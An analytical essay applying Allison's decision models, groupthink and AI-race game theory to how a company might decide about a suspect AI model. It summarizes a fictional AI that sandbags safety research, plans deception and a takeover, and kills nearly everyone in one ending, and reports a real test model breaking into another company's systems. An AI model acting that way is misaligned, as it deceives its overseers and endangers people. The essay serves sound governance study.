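# How AI companies and governments would decide in a crisis: Allison's three models and groupthink

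## Which decisions are at issue, and who would make them?

Scholars have offered several theories of how governments decide what to do in a crisis. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, set out three of them in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), using each to explain the missile crisis. The rational-actor model (Model I) explains a government's action as the choice of a single agent that picks the best means to its goals. The organizational-process model (Model II) explains it as the output of large organizations following existing routines. The governmental-politics model (Model III), which Allison first called bureaucratic politics, explains it as the result of bargaining among people with different positions, interests and power. The psychologist Irving Janis developed a fourth theory, groupthink, and used it to explain the failed Bay of Pigs invasion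 of Cuba in 1961. In groupthink, a close-knit group's drive for agreement overrides its realistic appraisal of the alternatives.

All four theories grew out of decisions about war and foreign policy. The companies that build advanced AI may face decisions with similar stakes, such as whether to keep using an AI system they suspect of working against them. Such a decision is a branch point, meaning that different choices lead to very different outcomes.

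### A vote on a suspect AI system

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one such branch point in detail. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By September 2027 its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself, but the people at OpenBrain have only signs that something is wrong.

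The first sign comes from tests by Agent-3, an older model. Agent-4 does better on some safety-research tasks when random noise disturbs its internal workings. Noise should make it do worse, so it is probably disrupting a deliberate effort to do the work badly. Probes that read the model's internal activity, roughly as an EEG reads a brain, also show copies of Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover when their tasks give them no reason to. The web edition by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, adds that OpenBrain's researchers find reasonably clear evidence that if a model were scheming against them, their training would not correct it and their tests would not reveal it. That doesn't prove Agent-4 is scheming. As for the other evidence, the less worried staff reply that the probes give false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could surely do little harm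 while Agent-3 watches it inside secure datacenters.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Company leaders are interested, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and Congress sends out subpoenas. The White House rewrites its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The committee hears both sides, and the chief executive, feigning neutrality, proposes a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

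The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves it, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share thoughts, brings in several dozen outside researchers, questions isolated copies until their accounts contradict one another, and shuts the system down. The company loses its lead over the Chinese rival but rebuilds it by early 2028 with models whose reasoning people can read.

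Two of the committee's ten members would have to change their votes to turn one ending into the other, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give almost no account of why they would. They attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the leak and the backlash happen before the fork, so the committee that votes to continue faces the same pressure. This gap exists because the group wrote the racing ending first, as the one that seemed most plausible, and then looked for a hopeful path from the same starting point. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is the better choice, though it does not recommend the rest of that branch as a plan. The vote is fictional, so it is not evidence of how a real committee would behave, but it is a useful example because the scenario specifies the evidence, the committee's members and the stakes, yet barely explains the decision.

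### Who holds such decisions now

For now, the companies decide first. Each leading company has a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. At the framework's highest danger level, "Critical", a model needs safeguards even while it is still under development.

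OpenAI reached that level in the summer of 2026. During internal testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the pause that followed and OpenAI's finding that a different unreleased model, Astra, posed a Critical cybersecurity risk. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, was still on hold when it announced its new controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). So a leading company can stop on its own initiative, but this pause lasted only two weeks and followed an actual break-in, which is a much easier case than OpenBrain's ambiguous signs. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite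 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The new rules may well be stricter, but OpenAI still writes the rules that bind it.

Anthropic, another leading developer, involves slightly more people when its decision to proceed with a risky model rests partly on marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what competitors are already creating. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must then approve the decision, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic introduced this rule in February 2026 as it dropped a firmer one, its pledge to stop training a model past a set threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive's reason, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", which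 is the same worry about rivals that the fictional committee has.

The government's part is much less settled. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists loss of control among its risks and provides for reporting critical safety incidents outside the company, but it is unclear what officials would do with those reports. Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, published in August 2026, reports that the White House was close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted government to control the tools for slowing AI development and make the decisions about using them. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to create such tools, which suggests that the government did not yet have them.

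If a company brought an emergency to the government, it would probably go to the National Security Council, the president's forum of senior officials for foreign and security decisions, or to a smaller group drawn from it. Allison described crisis responses as debated among the White House, the State, Defense and Treasury departments, the CIA and anyone else who had managed to join the discussion. His main example, the Cuban missile crisis, is also the most closely studied case of such a group at work.

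### The missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba, and the pictures showed Soviet missiles that could strike the United States with nuclear warheads. President Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October. He had told the public in September that there was no evidence of such weapons in Cuba, and had warned of grave consequences if any appeared. He now assembled a group of some fifteen advisers, the ExComm, and told them to drop everything else. For most of a week they met in secret and argued over six options, which Allison sets out with the case for and against each:

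1. Do nothing. Americans had long lived within range of Soviet missiles, and the greater danger might be an overreaction.
2. Apply diplomatic pressure, through the United Nations or on the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev directly, perhaps with an offer to withdraw American missiles from Turkey and Italy. The Soviets could veto anything in the Security Council, and the missiles would become operational while the diplomats talked.
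3. Approach Fidel Castro in secret and press him to break with Moscow. But the missiles were Soviet property, and Soviet troops guarded them.
4. Invade. That would remove Castro along with the missiles, at the price of a battle with 20,000 Soviet troops and perhaps a Soviet move against Berlin.
5. Bomb the missile sites. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and the attack it thought necessary, at least 500 sorties, would kill Russians.
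6. Blockade the island against military shipments. A blockade did nothing about the missiles already there, but it was a middle course between inaction and attack, and it left the next step to Khrushchev.

Kennedy, who at first leaned towards an air strike, announced a blockade on 22 October. He called it a quarantine because a blockade raised questions in international law. The Soviet ships carrying arms turned back, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba. His brother Robert, the attorney general, also assured the Soviet ambassador that the American missiles would leave Turkey, a promise the White House kept secret for years. Kennedy put the chance that the crisis would lead to war at between one in three and even.

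### Who moves the pieces

People usually ask why the United States chose a blockade. The question assumes, as Allison noticed, that the United States acted as a single decision-maker and that the blockade was a choice, which leaves only the purpose to be found. He argued that foreign policy analysts, like ordinary newspaper readers, nearly always think this way without knowing it. Their implicit model determines in advance which facts they look for. He compared it to a fishing net, whose catch depends on its mesh and the pond where it is cast.

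Allison also uses the image of a chess game watched on a screen that shows each move but not who makes it. At first you would assume that a single player was moving the pieces with a plan to win (Model I). After several games, you might notice the same rook, bishop and pawns attacking in the same fixed pattern, and suspect that a separate organization controlled those pieces and moved them by routine (Model II). Or you might see the black rook make a move that loses its own side a knight and gains nothing except that the rook becomes the black king's chief guardian. You might then suspect that several players shared the pieces and pursued their own ends (Model III). All three explanations fit the same moves.

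Outsiders can see an AI company's moves but not how it chose them. They might learn, for example, that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after a break-in. Someone who takes this to mean "OpenAI judged the risk too high" is already using Model I, and will next ask how the company estimated the risk. A Model II reader would ask which written procedure the break-in triggered. A Model III reader would ask who argued against the pause and what they got in return for giving way. Allison preferred an account that drew heavily on all three models to treating one as right and the others as wrong. He called them conceptual models and did not claim to have a satisfactory theory. He also thought the list was incomplete and suggested adding a psychological model, a gap that groupthink partly fills.

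### A hypothetical case

A simpler decision than OpenBrain's makes it easier to compare the four theories. Suppose that a company's tests suggest, ambiguously, that its best model is misaligned. The signs resemble those at OpenBrain, and each of them could have an innocent explanation. A rival is three months behind. Nobody has leaked anything, and no joint committee exists, so the decision lies with the company's own leaders. They have four options:

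- stop using and developing the model;
- pause for three months to investigate;
- continue, with more monitoring;
- tell the government and wait for its answer.

A three-month lead is generous. OpenBrain leads by two months, and in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario with several companies near the front, the closest rivals are only one month behind. A three-month pause would use up the whole lead unless the rival slowed down too. Going to the government would also amount to a pause, but someone else would decide how long it lasted.

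More monitoring attracts people because it is a middle course, as the blockade was in 1962. During the blockade, though, American forces gathered in Florida, which kept the harsher options open and made them more credible by the day. A misaligned model that keeps working under closer monitoring may use the time to make itself harder to stop, as Agent-4 does after the committee votes to continue. Whether a middle course helps depends on which side benefits from the delay, and the leaders in the hypothetical case do not know.

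### Explaining and predicting

Allison listed explanation and prediction among an analyst's separate tasks and spent nearly all of his paper on explanation. In principle the two are closely related. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that a full explanation shows why an event was to be expected, given the circumstances and some general laws. On that view, a prediction is the same argument made before the event.

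Explaining a past decision is much easier than forecasting one, because the analyst already knows the outcome. With Model I, an analyst reasons backwards from an action to a goal that would make it sensible. If Kennedy had bombed the missile sites instead of blockading Cuba, an analyst could have explained that just as easily by saying that the missiles were days from readiness and only force would remove them in time. A forecaster needs to know beforehand which goal will weigh most. Model III is hard to use for forecasting for a different reason, which is that it depends on who said what to whom. Allison thought that documents tend to hide such details, so an analyst must interview many of the participants before their memories fade, and a forecaster can't do that because the meeting hasn't happened yet.

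At the end of the paper Allison tried prediction anyway, "at the risk of being timely -- and in error", by asking when North Vietnam would surrender. He conceded that Models II and III needed far more information about the government in Hanoi than the public had. An outsider looking at an AI company is only somewhat better off, because the safety framework and the names of the directors are public. Outsiders may learn only later, from a lawsuit or a memoir, which executive trusts the head of the safety team and who is tired of hearing warnings. The theory that gives the fullest account afterwards may therefore be of little use in advance, while a cruder one that needs only public facts could be better at forecasting than at explaining. A forecaster has to put a probability on each of the hypothetical company's four options before its leaders meet.

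## What would a rational actor do?

Under Model I, the simplest of the four methods, a forecaster works out what the company wants, lists what it could do, and expects it to do whatever serves its aims best. Allison divided this reasoning into four parts, with a nation as the actor. The nation has goals, which amount to a single ranking of outcomes. It sees a set of options, and it has one estimate of the consequences of each. It then makes a value-maximizing choice, taking the option whose consequences rank highest. Disagreements inside the government play no role.

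Analysts mostly use this reasoning to infer the goal from the action. Allison's example is the work of Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two RAND Corporation specialists on the Soviet Union, who asked why Moscow had put missiles in Cuba and checked each possible motive against the details. They rejected the idea that Moscow was only probing American intentions, because the Soviets were installing intermediate-range missiles as well as medium-range ones. The intermediate-range missiles cost more and were easier to spot, which made no sense for a probe.

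### The blockade as the best move

Allison wrote his own Model I explanation of the blockade to illustrate the kind of account most historians were giving. In this account, the United States wanted the missiles out without a nuclear war. Because it had nuclear superiority, a Soviet nuclear reply to a limited American move would have been suicidal. Its much stronger forces around Cuba let it start with little force, threaten each further step credibly, and give Moscow time to retreat without humiliation. If fighting broke out, a naval battle in the Caribbean would suit the Americans best. All the other options had worse drawbacks, so the blockade was "the United States' only real option". Kennedy first leaned towards an air strike, which suggests that the blockade did not look like the only real option at the time.

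Allison also drew two general propositions from the model, which are more useful for predicting decisions. An actor becomes less likely to choose an option if its consequences get worse or its chance of success falls, and more likely to choose it if these improve. The analyst can apply these propositions without knowing exactly what the actor wants, and combining them with some facts can give surprising results, even though they sound trivial. In one of Allison's examples, two nuclear powers can each strike back after an attack. This makes nuclear war between them less likely but limited war more likely, because neither side expects a small war to turn into a nuclear one.

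For an AI company, the propositions imply that a shrinking lead makes a pause less likely and a break-in by one of its own models makes a pause more likely. The propositions give only the direction of the change, so a forecaster needs numbers to say what the hypothetical company would do.

### The hypothetical case in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that continuing with the suspect model is worth 100 to the company if the model is sound and −L if it is misaligned, which has probability p. Pausing for three months is worth 70 either way, because the company gives up part of its lead but avoids the disaster. The expected value of continuing is 100(1 − p) − pL, which exceeds 70 when p is below 30/(100 + L).

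The decision then depends on which losses the company counts. If it counts only its own (lawsuits, lost customers, a ruined product), L might be 100. If it also counts the harm to everyone else, L might be 1,000. Now suppose that if the company pauses, there is some chance that a rival launches an equally risky model, with the same probability p of a disaster that causes losses of 1,000.

| What the company takes into account | Value of continuing | Value of pausing | Continuing wins if p is below |
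|---|---|---|---|
| Its own losses only | 100 − 200p | 70 | 15% |
| Harm to others too | 100 − 1,100p | 70 | 2.7% |
| Harm to others, and a 50% chance that the rival launches | 100 − 1,100p | 70 − 500p | 5% |
| Harm to others, and a rival certain to launch | 100 − 1,100p | 70 − 1,000p | 30% |

The last two rows apply only if the rival will hold back when the company goes ahead, an assumption that people who argue "if we don't, they will" seldom state. If the rival would launch anyway, its risk counts equally against continuing and pausing, so it cancels out and the limit drops back to 2.7%. The argument therefore works in a race that only one company can win, but not when both will launch regardless.

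The leaders also need to estimate p. Suppose they thought misalignment was 1% likely before the tests, and that a misaligned model is five times as likely as a sound one to produce warning signs like these. By Bayes' rule, p is now about 4.8%. A company that counts harm to others should then pause, unless it also believes in the 50% chance of a rival launch, in which case continuing is very slightly better. If a misaligned model were only twice as likely to produce the signs, p would be 2% and continuing would be better in all four rows. The less worried staff at OpenBrain were in effect arguing about this ratio when they said that the probes gave false alarms.

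If more monitoring caught half of all disasters in time, the limit for a company that counts harm to others would rise from 2.7% to 5%. But monitoring also uses computing power. The journalist Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20% of computing power. If that overhead cut the value of continuing by a fifth, which is only a rough conversion, the limit would fall to 1.7%, below the 2.7% without extra monitoring.

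Stopping for good is never the best option on these figures, because it costs more than a pause and prevents no more harm. Telling the government costs about as much as a pause, but the company also loses control over when the pause ends. It could still be the best option if officials could hold the rival back too, which the company can't do alone.

### What Allison's version lacks

The political scientists Bendor and Hammond argued in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that Allison's Model I was too simple to be compared fairly with his other two models. They said it treats a choice as a single event, although the effects may arrive over years, and two actors with the same goals will choose differently if one is more patient. It often looks for one goal behind an action, although a rational actor can have several. They also said it ignores uncertainty and how an opponent might respond.

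The complaint about uncertainty is a little unfair to Allison's 1968 paper, because its general principle includes the actor's estimates of probability. But the paper doesn't account for attitudes to risk. The table assumes that the leaders care only about the average outcome. Leaders who dread a very bad outcome would pause at a lower p, while leaders who would gamble everything on first place might continue at a higher one.

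Neglecting opponents is a more serious flaw. The analysis so far treats the rival as a fixed 50% chance, but a real rival watches what the company does and chooses its actions in response. Analyzing such a rival requires game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

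The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Bendor and Hammond give it in general form, with two players who can each cooperate or defect. Here, cooperating means pausing and defecting means continuing. The company's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | R, R | S, T |
| **Company continues** | T, S | P, P |

The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. The company does better by continuing whether the rival pauses (T rather than R) or continues (P rather than S). The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get P, although both would have preferred R. An analyst therefore can't reliably infer goals from actions. One who saw both companies racing and concluded that they wanted a race would be wrong.

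In the game of chicken, two players head for a collision and each hopes that the other will give way. Bendor and Hammond use these payoffs:

| | Player 2 concedes | Player 2 aggresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 concedes** | 0, 0 | −3, 8 |
| **Player 1 aggresses** | 8, −3 | −10, −10 |

Here each player does better to give way if the other will not, since −3 is better than −10. The game has two equilibria in which one player aggresses and the other concedes, and the payoffs don't determine who does which. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random, aggressing with probability 8/15. Both then aggress about 28% of the time, even though both are rational. Bendor and Hammond conclude that any of the four outcomes could plausibly occur.

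In their last matrix, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The United States decides whether to inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union decides whether to install missiles. Close inspection deters the Soviets from installing missiles, but if they aren't installing any, the Americans do better to inspect casually, and then the Soviets do better to install them. The only equilibrium is for both sides to randomize, and with these payoffs the Soviets install missiles three times in five. So even a forecaster who knew both sides' goals could predict only the probability that the Soviets would install missiles.

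### Models of an AI race

Whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely a disaster is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a developer that always plays safe earns 59 points on average against another safe one, but only 5.4 against one that always plays unsafe. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns about 122 if no disaster occurs. If these are the only two strategies, mutual unsafe play is the only equilibrium when unsafe play carries a disaster risk below 51.5%, and mutual safe play is the only one when the risk is above 92.1%. Between those values both are equilibria, and each developer does best by matching the other, so a forecaster has to know what the developers expect of each other as well as the payoffs. The percentages apply only to this game, but the shift from a dilemma to a coordination problem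 as the risk rises should hold more widely.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model of the AI race in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses it to study promises by AI companies to share extraordinary profits. Each team has a capability, which is the speed it could reach with no precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e, the enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

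Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up will stay behind only if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the leader can choose a safety of at most Δ/e without being overtaken. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.3 allows 0.6, and a lead of 0.5 allows full safety. At an enmity of 1, where a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety of only 0.1.

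Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. Knowing more tends to increase the danger, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. However, the game takes place in a single step and lets teams trade safety for speed exactly one for one, so its percentages mean little outside it. Its main prediction is that teams cut safety more when their lead is short and they hate their rival.

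Some later models are more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the catastrophe doesn't affect the players' choices, because it would hit both of them whoever caused it. Similarly, in the last row of the table above, the rival is certain to launch if the company pauses, so the limit is 30% however large the harm to others.

Other models leave more room for restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) takes up a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a pause to a full race, and share the risk of disaster once their capabilities exceed a rising safety threshold. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and holding back are equilibria. Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more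 patient firms all favor holding back. But the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, so two firms that have started to race may keep racing when they no longer need to.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the matrix in which each side should race whatever the other does has the wrong payoffs. It argues that racing endangers the racer too, that the prize may be smaller than racers assume, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The leaders' choice therefore depends on what they believe the payoffs are. A leader who expects a rival's victory to be a disaster in itself will see a prisoner's dilemma, while a colleague who fears it less will see a game that both sides could win by waiting.

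*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pull towards racing into three parts: impatience, the share of the danger that falls on other people, and the contest for first place. The 30 points the hypothetical company loses by pausing combine impatience and the contest, and the difference between an L of 100 and an L of 1,000 is the danger to others. Liability law could make the company pay for more of that danger, and an agreement with the rival could reduce the contest.

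### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Companies do not publish their payoffs, but some of this reasoning appears in their rules. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line. The announcement and the framework set the same conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system. It may then lower its own safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, it publicly admits the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's.

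These conditions fit some dangers better than others. If a rival's unguarded model already helps terrorists make a weapon, a second such model may add little, because an attacker needs only one. But each misaligned model is a separate danger, and a rival's recklessness does not make one's own model safer. The clause also applies only to what a rival has already done. The hypothetical company's rival is three months behind and has launched nothing, so fear of a launch would not be enough. And OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above the rival's level still ties them to that level, much as the leader's safety in the 2016 race model depends on how close the runner-up is.

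The clause apparently still stands, although OpenAI has been rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI judged its new model, Astra, by the existing version (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Later that month it was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards, and no replacement for the existing version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra and did not invoke the clause.

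OpenAI's public arguments have come to resemble the prisoner's dilemma. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which the company argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the labs and government measures that "shift incentives". This is the textbook remedy for the dilemma, since rules that punish defection change the payoffs. Anthropic likewise pointed to competitors when it loosened its policy in 2026. Leaders may well believe this argument, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not slow down.

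### Are AI companies ordinary profit maximizers?

One way to settle a company's goal in advance is to assume that AI companies, like other companies, want profit. Training the best models takes enormous sums, which only big technology companies and large investors can supply. These backers expect a return and can take their money and computing power elsewhere, so a company that gave up much profit for safety would fall behind a less scrupulous one. On this view, companies keep their charters and safety frameworks only while they cost little. People who hold this view often cite November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's main backer, offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days.

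This assumption gives definite predictions. A profit maximizer counts only its own losses, so its limit is 15%, while the limit for a company that counts everyone's losses is 2.7%. If p is 10%, continuing is worth 80 to the profit maximizer, which would continue, and −10 to the other company, which would pause.

A pure profit maximizer might have been as cautious as OpenAI was in the summer of 2026. Besides the two-week pause, the company delayed parts of Astra's development, did not restart its largest training run until 28 August, and made its expensive monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. These steps slowed its work, but they followed a break-in at another company's systems, and a second one could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation. The delay was also short. By 1 September OpenAI had judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and planned to release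 it soon.

A better test would be a costly pause over ambiguous warning signs that no customer or court was likely to discover. Outsiders rarely hear of such a pause, or of a decision not to make one, so the public record consists mostly of cases where safety and reputation favored the same decision. Leaders who all want to maximize profit may also disagree about how to do it. One who believes that the first company to build superhuman AI will take the whole market will try to get there first, while one who sells mostly to banks will try to avoid scandal, and they would treat the same warning differently.

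Even so, the assumption is a reasonable default where safety is expensive and the harm would fall on outsiders. Profit gives a company a reason to fix faults that customers can see, but they cannot see hidden misalignment. A forecaster using only Model I might therefore give the hypothetical company about a two-thirds chance of continuing with more monitoring and put most of the remaining probability on a pause. This estimate rests on a guess about what the leaders count as a loss, and the mathematics cannot improve that guess. Forecasting contests that include game theorists offer some evidence on whether such reasoning helps.

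### What would count against the model

Critics of Model I say that analysts can use it to rationalize anything. If p, L and the company's attitude to risk are all left free, an analyst can make almost any single choice fit the model. The analyst can explain continuing at a p of 10% by saying that the company counted only its own losses, pausing at 3% by saying that it cared about the public, and pausing at 1% by saying that it was cautious by nature.

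A series of choices is harder to reconcile with the rational actor model than a single choice. Bendor and Hammond point out that a single rational actor must have consistent preferences, so a company that prefers pausing to continuing, and continuing to calling in the government, cannot also prefer calling in the government to pausing. Allison's model also predicts that an actor becomes less likely to choose an option as its drawbacks grow. A company would contradict this if, with the same evidence and the same leaders, it paused when its rival was one month behind but refused to pause when the rival was six months behind, because pausing is riskier when the rival is closer.

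The clearest evidence against the model would be a decision that changed for reasons unrelated to the company's interests, such as one director missing the meeting or the safety team presenting its memo last. The two votes in *AI 2027* come close to this.

Surprises also count against Model I, but only weakly. According to Bendor and Hammond, the actor in Allison's version has complete information, so it should never be surprised. But OpenAI was surprised by the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that the company had no monitoring running on it because it had underestimated what the model could do. This refutes the simplest version of Model I, but not a version that allows for uncertainty, since a company that thinks a model is weak may reasonably decide not to spend a fifth of its computing power on monitoring it. Repeated mistakes in the same direction would be stronger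 evidence against Model I, because a rational actor would learn to correct for them. So would finding that some staff had known how capable the model was while the people who decided on monitoring had not, because Model I treats the company as a single actor, which could not both know something and not know it.

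## How much do existing routines settle in advance?

People in one part of an organization often know things that people in another part don't, and Model II is built around facts like this. Allison describes a government as a collection of loosely allied organizations, each "with a substantial life of its own". Leaders can disturb what these organizations do, but they can't control it in detail. An analyst using Model II asks which organization produced each part of an event and what procedures it already had for doing so. Allison took the idea from studies of firms and offered it as a set of tendencies, which he compared to the early generalization that most solids expand when heated.

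### From a problem to an output

Nobody in a government can attend to everything, so governments divide problems among departments. In Washington, the State Department handles diplomacy, the Treasury handles economic affairs and the CIA handles intelligence. Each department needs some power to act alone, or nothing would get done, so individual departments decide much of what the government does.

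Each department then develops its own priorities. It hires and promotes people who share its outlook, and its allies in Congress and industry push for the same priorities. In Allison's example, promotion in the US Air Force depended on years of service to the flying mission, so its constant search for new manned bombers was predictable. The Air Force's working goals were mostly to avoid certain outcomes, such as a smaller share of the military budget. When Kennedy's first budget gave it about 4% more money but a smaller share of the total, its leaders protested loudly. An organization's goals often conflict, and it copes by attending to them one at a time, as each problem reaches the unit that cares about it.

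Hundreds of people can act together only if they follow rules that are easy to learn and apply. A standard operating procedure is such a rule for a familiar kind of task. An organization's repertoire is the limited set of rehearsed actions it can carry out at a given time. Allison compares this to a football quarterback calling a play that the team has already learned. Leaders who call for something outside the repertoire may not get it. In 1914 the Russian army had no way to carry out a partial mobilization, so Tsar Nicholas II could only order it to mobilize fully or not at all.

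When no rehearsed action fits, people look for a solution first near the symptom and near what they are already doing. Organizations also avoid uncertainty. Rather than estimate how likely various futures are, most make agreements with other departments and with allies, and prepare for a few standard scenarios. The Tactical Air Command designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, and it largely kept to that scenario during the Vietnam War, even though ground troops needed close air support.

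Routines change slowly. In March 1940 General George Marshall asked for a branch of Army intelligence that would evaluate information. The staff grew, but by the end of 1941 the new people had joined the existing work against subversion. Allison expects dramatic change only after an undeniable failure, when outsiders demand change, staff resist it less, and people committed to it replace some key members. Otherwise his rule is that "the best prediction of t+1 is t", meaning that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it does today. It may even continue a program after the costs exceed the benefits, because people inside have a stake in it.

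This rule requires less of a forecaster than Model I does. The forecaster only needs to find out what an AI company's staff are doing now and what they have practiced, without guessing what the company counts as a loss.

### Warnings and habits

Allison illustrates the rule with Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had a war warning from the Navy, news that Japan had changed its codes, and intercepted orders for Japanese embassies to destroy their code machines. The FBI had also told him that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. A Model I analyst who assumed the officers were honest and competent would have expected the fleet at sea, air patrols around the island, a staffed warning center, and an alert to the Army. None of this happened, and the Navy followed the same routine on 7 December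 as it had the day before.

The Japanese attack on the Philippines succeeded although the Americans had nine hours' warning. General MacArthur had ordered the heavy bombers moved to a safer airfield, but the Army had kept reinforcing the island, which it knew how to do.

The rule predicts the defenders' behavior well here but the attackers' badly. Someone who predicted on 6 December that Japan would do the same thing the next day would have missed the attack. But the Japanese navy had rehearsed it for months, so a forecaster who knew about the training might have seen it coming. The rule therefore has to count what an organization is practicing as part of what it is doing today.

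The Soviet missile sites in Cuba are a similar puzzle for Model I. Khrushchev's plan depended on secrecy, yet Soviet crews did not camouflage the sites, and they laid them out in their characteristic pattern. Under Model II, the crews were building the sites the way they knew how, though Bendor and Hammond point out that the pattern may also have had sound engineering reasons. Soviet habits also helped the Americans find the missiles. Colonel Wright, a US intelligence officer, noticed that the antiaircraft missiles in western Cuba formed the same trapezoid as those that guarded strategic missiles in the Soviet Union, which helped lead analysts to the area where the U-2 photographed the missiles on 14 October.

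Allison shows how American routines slowed the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba. After China shot down a U-2 on 9 September, the committee that approved flights kept the planes away from western Cuba, where they might meet antiaircraft missiles. On 12 September an agent saw the rear of a strategic missile on the road, but his report reached CIA headquarters on 21 September, a normal delay. On 19 September, before it arrived, the heads of intelligence had concluded that the Soviets would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The committee finally approved a flight over the west on 4 October, but the CIA and the Air Force then argued over whose pilots should fly it, and it took place on 14 October.

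Routines also affected what Kennedy thought he could choose. He and most of his advisers initially liked the idea of a small, precise air strike on the missile sites. The Air Force, which had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, instead proposed a much larger attack that would guarantee success. Its planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and concluded that only extensive bombing was sure to hit them. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving a missile took six days. The small strike then became a real option, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade.

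### The Navy and the blockade line

In Allison's most dramatic example, the Navy supposedly didn't carry out an order. On 23 October the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to decide. By most accounts Kennedy agreed at once, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, gave the order over the Navy's emotional protests. Allison doubted that the blockade line ever moved. The Navy had planned an arc 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba, and from the place and time of the first boarding, on 26 October, he calculated that the destroyer involved had been waiting on that arc. A Soviet tanker had also reached Havana on 23 October, where a crowd on the dock honored its crew for running the blockade. Allison concluded that the Navy's resistance had probably forced Kennedy to let one or more Soviet ships through.

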